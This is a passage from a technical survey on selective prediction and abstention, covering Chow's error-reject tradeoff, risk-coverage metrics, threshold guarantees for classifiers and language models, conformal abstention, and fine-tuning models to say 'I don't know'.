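Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) points out that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone. The formula for E(t) needs only the density f, which an engineer can find by counting how many inputs the system rejects at each threshold, without knowing the correct answer for any of them. However, the system's probabilities have to be accurate. An overconfident system would appear to make fewer errors than it does.

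As a designer raises the threshold, the borderline predictions are more likely to be correct, so each further rejection removes less error. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) draws the same conclusion from Chow's relation, finding that rejection is most effective at first and becomes less effective as the target error rate falls. A 1992 test of machines that read handwritten digits shows how quickly this can happen. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, fitted a three-constant formula to each machine's results on 58,646 digits. The table below uses their constants for the machine entered by AEG to calculate the slope of the fitted curve at four rejection rates.

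| Rejection rate | Unconditional error rate | Implied rejection cost (d) | Implied error penalty (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5% | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.095 | 9.5 |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.037 | 26 |

This machine would have misread nearly two thirds of the first digits it rejects. Once it has rejected 10% of all digits, it would misread only about one in ten of the next digits it could reject. An operator who chooses that rejection rate is treating an error as about ten times as bad as sending a digit to a clerk. If the real ratio is nearer to three, the machine is rejecting too much. This check works even if the machine's confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the one-in-ten figure comes from counting errors.

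When there are too few test inputs for the curve to have a smooth slope, the slope of a straight line between two points gives the same information. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) proves that any two operating points have a break-even rejection cost, below which the point with more rejections is better. Moving from eight accepted predictions to three removes two errors and adds five rejections, so the break-even cost is 2/5. This corresponds to λ = 1.5, the penalty at which both points score 3 in the table of scores.

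### Averaging over all the points

Researchers comparing ways of computing confidence often have no particular application in mind, and therefore no penalty to apply. They usually use the AURC. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that the AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors.

This is because selective risk is the number of errors divided by the number of accepted predictions. If the most confident prediction is wrong, that error makes the selective risk 100% at the first cut-off, then adds 50 percentage points at the second and 33 at the third. Averaged over ten cut-offs, it adds 0.293 to the area, while an error in tenth place adds only 0.01. In the ten-prediction example, the error in fourth place accounts for 0.110 of the total of 0.189, more than the other three errors together.

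Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the weight for large samples. If a share p of all predictions have lower confidence than a given error, that error has a weight of −ln(1 − p), on a scale where the average weight is 1. The weight is 0.7 for an error in the middle of the ranking, 4.6 at the 99th percentile and 6.9 at the 99.9th, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1.

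Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with the unconditional error rate from Chow's plot, which they call generalized risk. Its average over all cut-offs is the area under the generalized risk coverage curve, or AUGRC. For the ten predictions, the generalized risk is 0 at the first three cut-offs, 0.1 at the next three, 0.2 at the next two, and then 0.3 and 0.4, which averages 0.14. A perfect ordering would average 0.10. In the AUGRC, each error counts in proportion to the number of cut-offs at which the system accepts it, so even in a large sample the most confident error has only about twice the average weight.

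The difference of 0.04 has a simple meaning. In four pairs of predictions, a wrong one ranks above a right one, and each such pair adds 1/10², or 0.01. For large samples, Traub and colleagues derive

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

where a is the accuracy at full coverage and AUROC_f is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The second term is what a perfect ordering would leave, and the first is the price of misordering. On the ten predictions, AUROC_f is 20/24 and the formula gives 0.12. The plain average is 0.02 higher because ten cut-offs are a coarse approximation to a continuous curve, and the discrepancy shrinks as the sample grows.

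The system with the lower AUGRC also has the higher average score over all cut-offs, whatever λ is. This follows because a system with coverage c and generalized risk G answers a share c − G of all questions correctly and a share G wrongly, so its average score per question at that cut-off is c − (1 + λ)G. The AURC doesn't have this property. But a designer who knows λ will choose the best cut-off instead of averaging over all of them, and then either area can mislead. For example, suppose two systems each get six of ten predictions right.

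| | Errors in places | AURC | AUGRC | Best score at λ = 1 | Best score at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1, 8, 9, 10 | 0.358 | 0.16 | 5 | 0 |
| System B | 4, 6, 8, 9 | 0.229 | 0.17 | 3 | 3 |

System A has six misordered pairs to System B's seven, so its AUGRC is lower. But its AURC is much higher because its most confident prediction is wrong. At λ = 1 the designer would answer seven questions with System A and accept the one error. At λ = 9 that error makes answering any questions with System A worse than answering none. System A is better at penalties up to 3, and System B at higher ones. AURC's heavy weight on confident errors therefore suits applications with very high penalties, but there is no reason to assume such penalties in a general-purpose comparison. When some coverages are clearly irrelevant, Traub and colleagues suggest measuring the area only over the others.

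To test how much the choice of area matters in practice, they ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by both measures, using 500 random resamples of each test set. The three best scores changed on five of the six datasets. This shows that published rankings depend on the measure, but not which measure is better. Part of the change may come from tuning, because they also used each area to choose some of the methods' settings.

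Tuning can't explain one of the largest changes in rank. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a score from a method called Deep Gamblers rises from eighth place to third even with identical settings. Compared with a rival score based on randomly switching off parts of the network, it had a more accurate classifier and ordered the predictions better, yet its AURC was worse. The classifier made 446 errors, but a handful of very confident ones accounted for most of the harm to its AURC. Those photographs were ambiguous or had the wrong label. When the label was wrong, the classifier may have been right, so the AURC can give its largest weights to errors in the test set rather than errors by the system.

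### The gap to perfect ordering

The excess AURC, which is 0.076 for the ten predictions, is the AURC minus the area for a perfect ordering. Researchers introduced it to measure the quality of the ordering separately from the classifier's accuracy, but the separation is imperfect because the perfect ordering is an ordering of the system's own predictions. If the system in the example deliberately gave a wrong answer to its eighth question, its excess AURC would fall from 0.076 to 0.045, even though the system would be worse.

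This has happened in practice. One machine in the 1992 test appeared to reject errors far more efficiently than the others. Geist and Wilkinson found that for 90% of the digits it rejected, its designers had submitted an illegal character as the answer, so each of those rejections was certain to remove an error.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure the shortfall at each coverage separately. If a classifier with accuracy a ordered its predictions perfectly, it would make no errors up to coverage a, and its accuracy at any higher coverage c would be a/c. The gap is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy. For the ten predictions, the gap is 0.2 at 50% coverage and 0 at 80%.

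Even the best possible confidence score usually has a higher selective risk than a perfect ordering, which ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. In the previous section's example, inputs fell into four equal groups with error chances of 1%, 5%, 15% and 40%. The overall accuracy is about 85%, so a perfect ordering would have no errors at 50% coverage. A score based on the true error probabilities would accept the two safest groups and still have a selective risk of 3%, because those probabilities don't identify which individual answers are wrong. If a worse score accepts the 15% group in place of the 5% group, the risk is 8%. A better score could remove 5 of the 8 percentage points between that risk and the perfect ordering's.

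Rabanser and Papernot divide the causes of the gap into five.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise in the data | A mark that could equally be a 4 or a 9 |
| Limits of the classifier | An error that a more capable network would have avoided |
| Ranking errors | Accepting a risky input and rejecting a safer one |
| Sampling | Chance variation in a finite test set |
| Training and data shift | Incomplete training, or test data unlike the training data |

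Rabanser and Papernot state that the gap is at most the sum of the five terms, but the inequality can fail as printed, because the term for the limits of the classifier is zero for any yes-no classifier that always answers "yes". Suppose "yes" is right with probability 0.3 for every input. At 30% coverage the gap is 0.7, while noise contributes 0.3 and no other term makes up the difference. Redefining the term as the accuracy lost relative to the best possible classifier repairs the inequality, but the first two terms then add up to the whole selective risk, which the gap can never exceed anyway. The five terms are therefore more useful as a list of causes than as a numerical breakdown of the gap. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, since a more capable network often ranks its answers better as well.

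Most of the experiments change one cause at a time and measure how the whole gap changes. Larger networks had smaller gaps on photographs. Gaps were larger on images that human labelers disagreed about, digitally corrupted images, and tissue slides from a hospital that wasn't in the training data.

They also tested two sizes of Google's language model Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They used the probability of the answer's first token as the confidence score. Going from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and lowered the excess AURC from 0.107 to 0.082. The smaller model's excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

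This last comparison is weaker evidence about noise than it seems. A model that gets nearly every easy question right has few errors to rank above correct answers, so its excess AURC has to be small. The researchers also sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so a question with a definite answer that few people or models know would count as noisy.

### Why rescaling confidence doesn't help

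Calibration, a common remedy for overconfidence, adjusts the scores so that answers scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Many calibration methods pass every score through one increasing function. If the function turns 0.95 into 0.80 and 0.90 into 0.70, the first prediction still ranks above the second. Because the ranking is unchanged, the system accepts the same predictions at every coverage, and the risk-coverage curve stays the same. In the ten-prediction example, the error in fourth place stays ahead of three correct answers after any such rescaling.

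Calibration is still useful for choosing a point on the curve, because accurate probabilities let a designer set the threshold directly from the error penalty. But calibration can't produce a better set of points to choose from, and it can make the set worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives all the scores within a range the same new value, which destroys their order.

Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, is a partial exception. It divides the raw numbers a network computes for each class by a constant T before they are converted into probabilities. This preserves the order of the inputs when there are two classes, but can change it when there are three or more, because the effect depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with raw numbers of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At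 T = 1 the top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first input ranks higher. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second ranks higher. Such swaps happen only when the two inputs have similar top probabilities, so the gain is small.

Their experiments support this. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling made the probabilities much more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most. One network may give two images the same confidence of 0.9, but if the five networks agree on the first image and disagree on the second, the average ranks the first higher. No rescaling of a single score could separate the two. Five fine-tuned copies of the smaller Gemma model showed the same pattern. Averaging also changes some predictions, so some of the improvement may not come from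 better ranking.

To test whether a better ranking was available, Rabanser and Papernot trained a second, small network to predict from the classifier's internal features whether each of its predictions would be wrong. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence score does, the features contain information about errors that the score omits. On CIFAR-100, a single network's score omitted a lot of this information, with or without temperature scaling, while the score from an average of five networks omitted little.

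### Systems that give only one point

All of these comparisons need a confidence score for every prediction. Participants in the 1992 test could submit either a file of confidence scores or a file that marked each digit as accepted or rejected. As Geist and Wilkinson explain, a confidence file gives the whole curve, while a rejection file gives only one point on it.

Geist also read 10,000 of the digits himself and marked the ambiguous ones with a question mark. He rejected 1.22% of the 10,000 and got 0.35% of the rest wrong. The best machine's error rate at that rejection rate was more than four times as high. But he couldn't draw a curve for himself, because people find it hard to attach a number to their confidence, even though they readily decline ambiguous digits.

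A language model that decides for itself when to write "I don't know" also gives only one coverage and one selective risk, and its replies don't show which answers it would withhold next if it abstained more often. Two such models can still be compared using the line between their points, which gives the error penalty at which they score the same. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SimpleQA, that penalty is 0.38.

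Researchers can force such a model to answer every question and draw a curve from its confidence scores. That curve shows the effect of applying a threshold to the scores, which may rank questions differently from the model's own decisions to abstain. Prompts that ask for more or less caution can add further points, but each point requires running the model again, and the model may answer some questions under a more cautious prompt that it declined under a less cautious one.

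## Choosing a threshold from data, from image classifiers to question answering

A risk-coverage curve shows which thresholds would have worked on the questions used to draw it. A designer has to choose a threshold from a limited sample before the real questions arrive, and wants some assurance that the error rate won't be much higher on new questions. Researchers have proved such guarantees for classifiers and, more recently, for language models. The guarantees bound different quantities, and nearly all assume that new questions resemble the sample.

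### Answering without error

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the strictest requirement, a selective risk of exactly zero. They assumed a noise-free problem in which the learner starts with a set of candidate rules, called hypotheses, and one of them gives the true class of every input.

Suppose a type of seed germinates only at or above a certain soil temperature, which is a whole number of degrees. In experiments it fails to germinate at 7 degrees and germinates at 11, so the cut-off must be 8, 9, 10 or 11. All four hypotheses give the same prediction for soil at 7 degrees or below and at 11 or above, so a classifier can answer there without risk of error. At 8, 9 and 10 degrees their predictions differ, so it abstains.

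This is El-Yaniv and Wiener's consistent selective strategy, which answers only where all hypotheses that fit the training data agree. They prove that no strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more often. Either answer at 10 degrees could be wrong, because the data can't rule out the hypotheses that predict the opposite. A classifier with a confidence score might well answer there anyway, since three of the four remaining cut-offs predict germination.

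The price is coverage. With m training examples and a finite number |F| of hypotheses, coverage is at least

1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this comes to 93%. For 1,000 hypotheses it falls to 30%. A learner that answers everything pays far less for the larger set, because the standard bound on its error rate grows with the logarithm of |F|. That bound only rises from about 0.8% to 1.0%. El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that their coverage bound can't be improved by more than constant factors in the worst case.

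With infinitely many hypotheses, the guaranteed coverage can be zero. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, straight lines separate two classes of points that lie on two arcs bulging toward each other. For any new point, however many the learner has already seen, some line separates it from its neighbors on the same arc and still classifies all the training points correctly, so the learner has to reject it. This is a worst case, and they guarantee useful coverage for straight-line classifiers when the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions.

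The assumption of noise-free data is harder to get around. A single wrong label can eliminate the true hypothesis, and no rule gives the right class every time for marks that could be either a 4 or a 9. Most later methods therefore allow some errors and try to limit how many.

### A guaranteed error rate for a trained network

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv let the user set the target. Their algorithm needs a trained network, a confidence score, a held-out sample of m labeled inputs, a target risk and an allowed failure probability δ. It doesn't change the network and only chooses a threshold, by binary search:

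1. Sort the held-out inputs by confidence and put the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the accepted inputs and the errors among them, and compute an upper bound on the true selective risk.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a looser threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise try a stricter one.
4. After about log₂ m steps, output the last threshold together with its bound.

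The bound in step 2 comes from the binomial distribution. Suppose the threshold accepts n inputs and the network gets k of them wrong. The bound is the value of b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs from n, and δ′ is δ divided by the number of steps. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true risk were b. Any higher risk would make so few errors even less likely.

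For example, with δ = 0.05 and a held-out sample of 1,000, the algorithm needs 10 steps, so δ′ is 0.005. If a threshold accepts 500 inputs with 10 errors, the observed risk is 2% but the bound is about 4.2%. With 50 errors among 2,500 accepted inputs and the same δ′, the observed risk would still be 2% but the bound would be about 2.8%. A small sample therefore reduces coverage, because the algorithm must choose a threshold whose observed risk is well below the target.

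Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With δ = 0.001, they chose thresholds using about 25,000 images and tested them on about 25,000 others. The table gives their test results for a network called ResNet-50. In the "five guesses" columns, a prediction counts as correct if the right category is among the network's top five.

| Target risk | Coverage, one guess | Selective risk, one guess | Coverage, five guesses | Selective risk, five guesses |
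|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 59.4% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% | 88.5% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% | not reported | not reported |
| 20% | 86.8% | 19.6% | not reported | not reported |

The best-known result is the 2% target with five guesses, which the paper describes as guaranteed with probability 99.9%. The test risk stayed below 2%, but the guarantee looks overstated. On the images used to choose the threshold, the network accepted about 14,800 and got about 270 of them wrong. With these numbers, the formula above gives a bound of about 2.3%, while the paper reports 2.0%. Guaranteeing 2% at δ = 0.001 would have required a stricter threshold and lower coverage.

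The proof also has a gap. It divides δ by the number of steps, which would be enough if the thresholds were fixed in advance, but the errors in the sample determine each threshold after the first. A strict proof has to allow for every threshold the search might have visited.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*: binary search may fail to find a threshold that meets the target. Binary search works when tightening the threshold always lowers the risk, but in the previous section's ten-prediction example, tightening it from 60% to 40% coverage raises the risk from 17% to 25%. A search for a 20% risk that started at 40% coverage would move to stricter thresholds and never try 60%. The search can even end with a risk bound above the target, so users have to check the bound the algorithm reports.

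### Networks that learn to reject

Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote that the most challenging open question was how to train the classifier and the selection rule together. Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri had published work on this for simpler classifiers in 2016, training a classifier and a separate rejection function together with a fixed penalty for each rejection. The separate function can reject regions that no threshold on the classifier's score would pick out.

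Geifman and El-Yaniv's SelectiveNet (2019) is a deep network with one output for the prediction and another for whether to give it. Training lowers the selective risk and penalizes the network if its coverage falls below a chosen level, so the network can specialize in the inputs it will answer. Changing the coverage level requires retraining, whereas a designer can move the threshold on a finished network in seconds. Joint training also doesn't guarantee any error rate. To get a guarantee, the designer still needs a held-out sample and a bound like the one above, with the network's selection output as the confidence score.

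### When the questions change

The binomial bound assumes that held-out and new inputs come from the same source. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied what happens when they don't. They trained BERT, an early language model, to answer a question by selecting a few words from a passage. The training questions came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

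BERT answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly but only 40% of the questions in NewsQA, which uses news articles. Suppose a developer wants a selective risk of at most 20% and has a large held-out sample of SQuAD questions. Answering every question meets this target on the sample, so the developer can set the threshold to accept them all. If half of the users' questions then resemble NewsQA, the selective risk is 39%. The threshold was calculated correctly, but the calculation assumed that users' questions would come from the same distribution as the sample, and they no longer do.

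A stricter threshold would have limited benefit, because the same probability corresponds to different accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions. When BERT gave its answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the other datasets. In a mixture, the model is therefore more confident on many unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones that it is more likely to get right.

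Kamath and colleagues trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer is correct. It is a random forest, a collection of simple decision trees, with seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the proposed answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that weren't in BERT's training data and 1,600 questions from one other dataset. They tested it on an equal mix of questions from SQuAD and from a third dataset that neither model had trained on. With five datasets besides SQuAD, there were 20 ways to pick one for training and another for testing, and the table gives the averages.

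| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, after also training BERT on the second dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on both datasets | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator trained on both datasets answered 56% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% for BERT's own probabilities. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD achieved about two thirds of this gain, so learning a better score mattered more than seeing unfamiliar questions. The name "calibrator" is slightly misleading, because it learns a new score, and only rescaling BERT's probabilities would have left the ranking unchanged. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* distinguishes between learning a more informative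 score, calibrating it and applying a threshold, and Kamath and colleagues' main improvement came from the first.

Removing passage length from the calibrator's inputs lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Passage length differs a lot between the datasets, so it probably helps the calibrator distinguish kinds of questions. Consistent with this, the calibrator had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source.

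These figures are not guarantees, because the researchers used the test set's correct answers to find where accuracy reached 80%. The benefit also depended on whether the second dataset resembled the third. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use text from web pages, each improved results on the other, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

A filter that rejected every unfamiliar question would have rejected many that BERT could answer, since BERT got between 40% and 48% right on four of the five unfamiliar datasets. The calibrator could also barely recognize questions that the passage didn't answer. It scored 54.0% on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions about similar passages, while always giving the more common response would have scored 48.9%. Predicting the model's errors and recognizing unanswerable questions appear to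 be different skills.

### What free text changes

BERT could only copy words from a passage, and even those answers were hard to grade correctly. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 answers from one pair of datasets that had been marked wrong despite the calibrator's high confidence in them. They found that 62% were valid alternatives or started or ended at a slightly different point from the reference answer, so the calibrator's confidence in those was justified.

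The problem is larger for a language model that writes its own answers, because it has no fixed list of classes and many wordings can be right. Long answers also have low probabilities whether or not they are right, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

A common substitute is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This requires deciding when two texts give the same answer, which can depend on the question. "London" and "Paris" are different cities, but both are correct if the question asks for any European capital. Checking for agreement also misses errors that the model makes every time.

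Choosing a threshold requires a sample of graded answers. Grading a classifier's answer only takes comparing its label with the correct one. For free text, developers usually measure how many words the answer shares with a reference answer or have another language model judge it, and either method can be wrong. A guarantee based on these grades limits only the errors the grader detects, and the system may make others that the grader misses.

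### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues developed a method for both the confidence score and the grading, and tested it on Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. The model first writes its most likely answer to a question, then generates ten more with some randomness. The same model judges how similar each of the ten is to the first answer, given the question. The confidence score is the number of matches, and the system abstains if the score is below a threshold.

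To choose the threshold they used conformal risk control, a technique that needs only a simple count. With n calibration questions and a target α, the rule picks the loosest threshold at which

(number of wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration questions and a target of 10%, it allows nine wrong answers.

The argument assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Questions drawn independently from one source satisfy this. With 99 calibration questions, the new question is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions, so if the system answers at most 10 of the 100 wrongly, the chance that it gets the new one wrong is at most 10%. The rule adds one error to the count because the result on the new question is still unknown. The argument also requires that a stricter threshold never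 increase the number of wrong answers, which is true because abstaining can only remove errors.

The added error has a large effect in small samples. On Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, the system abstained on 58% of questions after calibration on 15, but on only 14% after calibration on 20. At a target of 10%, the system can make no errors on 15 calibration questions, but it can make one on 20.

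The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can still give a threshold with more errors than the target. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested rules whose guarantees hold with high probability over the draw of the sample. With enough calibration questions, the better ones gave similar results.

A more important limitation is that the method bounds the unconditional error rate (the share of wrong answers among all questions), not the selective risk. A system that answers a tenth of all questions and gets half of those wrong has an unconditional error rate of 5%.

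The results for Temporal Sequences show this difference. The table gives averages for a target of 10% with 3,200 calibration questions. The last column is the errors divided by the coverage.

| Confidence score | Abstentions | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of matching answers | 11.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Probability of the answer's text | 21.9% | 8.4% | 10.8% |

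Counting matches was clearly better, with half as many abstentions and fewer errors. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well. This fits the explanation that text probabilities become less useful as answers get longer. In the second row, the system met its 10% target, but a user who reads only the answers it gave would see an error rate above 10%.

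Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also checked their graders by hand on 100 answers from each dataset. For TriviaQA, they counted an answer as correct if it contained at least half of the words in the reference answer, and this rule misgraded none. On the longer answers in Temporal Sequences, it misgraded 13, so they replaced it with similarity ratings from the language model and set the cut-off so that only four mistakes remained. By the same kind of conformal argument, the true error rate is then, on average, at most 5 percentage points higher than the graded one. This weakens the main guarantee considerably, because with a 5% target on graded errors, the true rate could be as high as 10%.

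### Bounding the errors among the answers given

Several methods from 2026 bound the selective risk itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) is the closest to the 2017 algorithm. Its more precise version uses the same binomial bound but replaces the binary search with a list of K thresholds fixed in advance. It computes a bound for each threshold with failure probability δ/K, then chooses the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target. This accounts for all K thresholds at once, which avoids the gap in the earlier proof. If no threshold passes, the method reports that the target is unattainable. The proof requires the calibration and test questions to be drawn independently from the same source.

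The confidence score is based on sampling ten answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely the answers spread over the groups. The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, averaged over 100 random splits into calibration and test halves. Each cell gives coverage, then selective risk. The models are small and old by 2026 standards.

| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Target 5% | Target 10% | Target 20% |
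|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 57%, 4.3% | 77%, 9.2% | 97%, 19.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39%, 4.1% | 61%, 9.0% | 87%, 19.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | no threshold in 86 of 100 splits | 13%, 7.1% | 65%, 18.5% |

Weaker models lose much more coverage under a strict target. In the 14 splits where the method found a threshold for Vicuna-13B at the 5% target, the selective risk averaged 5.5%. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method returns either no threshold or a safe one. When almost no sample yields a threshold, the few that do are likely to be ones that happen to make the model look better than it is. A developer who gets a threshold for a very strict target therefore has less assurance that it is safe than 1 − δ suggests.

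The experiments also depart from the theorem by testing every score in the calibration sample as a threshold and using δ without dividing it. Dong and Shinnou justify this by citing fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in a set order and needs no division because it stops at the first failure. But their published algorithm continues after a failure and returns the loosest threshold that passes. The averages in the table are good evidence that the method works on these questions, but the proof doesn't cover the procedure that produced them.

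Conformal risk control has a smaller safety margin than a binomial bound, so researchers have tried to extend it to selective risk. The difficulty is that selective risk can go up or down as the threshold changes. A method called LEC, published earlier in 2026, accepts as many answers as possible while

number of wrong answers given + 1 ≤ α × number of answers given.

This resembles the conformal rule, with the number of answers given in place of the number of questions. LEC looks for the loosest threshold at which the observed risk is under the target, but as the threshold loosens, a run of correct answers can bring that risk back under the target by luck. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on LEC, constructed an exact counterexample in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. With 25 calibration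 questions, a target of 20% and four levels of confidence, LEC's selective risk is 20.8%, so the rule doesn't guarantee its target.

Their replacement starts from a threshold certified as safe on separate data, then loosens it by a limited number of places in the ranking. The table compares LEC with the better of their two versions at a target of 20%. Each cell gives coverage, then selective risk.

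| Test and model | LEC | Certified method |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 99.96%, 16.0% | 77.5%, 7.8% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8%, 19.4% | 67.2%, 8.0% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8%, 20.2% | 39.0%, 10.4% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7%, 19.9% | 0.4%, 12.2% |

To meet the guarantee, the certified method declined more than a fifth of the CommonsenseQA questions for the larger model, which could have answered practically all of them within the target. On TriviaQA, the smaller model answered almost no questions. Part of this loss comes from how Wang and colleagues chose the starting threshold. When they chose it for high coverage instead of a large safety margin, the larger model's coverage on CommonsenseQA rose to 99.97%. They also report that Learn then Test, an older approach based on statistical tests, answered more questions than their method in 51 of 60 comparisons.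 Learn then Test bounds the risk of the particular threshold it returns, whereas their method bounds an average over calibration samples, so the new method's practical advantage is unclear.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee, which holds only in the limit of a very large calibration sample. At a target selective risk of 15%, the method answered 46% of the questions in CoQA, a test built from conversations, with an actual risk of 14.3%. Its coverage was about 6 percentage points higher than with a confidence bound.

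The grader may matter more than any of these refinements. Dong and Shinnou tested Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, as did Wang and colleagues. Dong and Shinnou report that it got 12.5% of all questions wrong, whereas in Wang and colleagues' experiments, LEC could answer only about a third of the questions before the selective risk reached 20%. The two groups may have used different prompts or given the model different material to read. But Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6, which may well accept some wrong answers. If so, their bound is valid for the error rate as graded but too low for the true error rate.

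The guarantees also apply only to the exact system that produced the calibration data. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies the binomial bound to mathematical answers that a system checks with the proof checker Lean. Its certificate covers the complete frozen pipeline, from writing candidate answers to translating them into Lean and searching for proofs. A developer who updates the model or changes the prompt has to calibrate again.

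### Which papers cite the older theory

Citations connect selective question answering to Chow's work on character readers. El-Yaniv and Wiener cite Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. Geifman and El-Yaniv cite the 1957 paper and El-Yaniv and Wiener. Kamath and colleagues cite Chow's 1957 paper, El-Yaniv and Wiener, and Geifman and El-Yaniv. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues cite all of these papers except Chow's.

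The link to methods that train a language model to say "I don't know" is looser. Wang and colleagues cite both El-Yaniv and Wiener and R-Tuning, a fine-tuning method from 2023. This shows that by 2026 some researchers saw the two as parts of one subject, but it isn't evidence that the older theory influenced R-Tuning. R-Tuning and selective classifiers both sort questions by whether the model is likely to answer them correctly, but R-Tuning puts the result into the model's training data, while a selective classifier uses it to set a threshold outside the model.

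In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues propose test questions that state the penalty for a wrong answer. The threshold that follows from such a penalty is equivalent to Chow's, but this alone doesn't show that they took it from him, since deriving it takes one line of algebra.

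## Fine-tuning language models on examples of "I don't know"

The methods in the previous section mostly leave the model unchanged and use a separate step to decide whether to show its answer. A developer can instead use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to write "I don't know" itself. It is hard to choose which training questions should get that response. One model may reliably answer a question that another can't, so, as *KARL* (2026) notes, developers have to probe each model and make new labels for it. Researchers call this approach refusal-aware instruction tuning.

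### R-Tuning step by step

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, set out the best-known version:

1. Ask the untuned model every training question once and compare its reply with the reference answer.
2. Put the questions it got right in a "certain" set and the others in an "uncertain" set.
3. Write a training text for each question. It contains the question, the reference answer, a sentence asking whether the model is sure, and then "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
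4. Fine-tune the model on these texts with the ordinary loss, which rewards a high probability for each next token. Only the answer and the statement of certainty count toward the loss.
5. At test time, let the model answer, add the same sentence followed by "I am", and compare the probabilities of "sure" and "unsure".

The training text still includes the correct answer to each uncertain question, so the model learns to answer everything and then mark some answers as doubtful. A variant called R-Tuning-R teaches the model to abstain instead, by replacing the answer to each uncertain question with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is not known."

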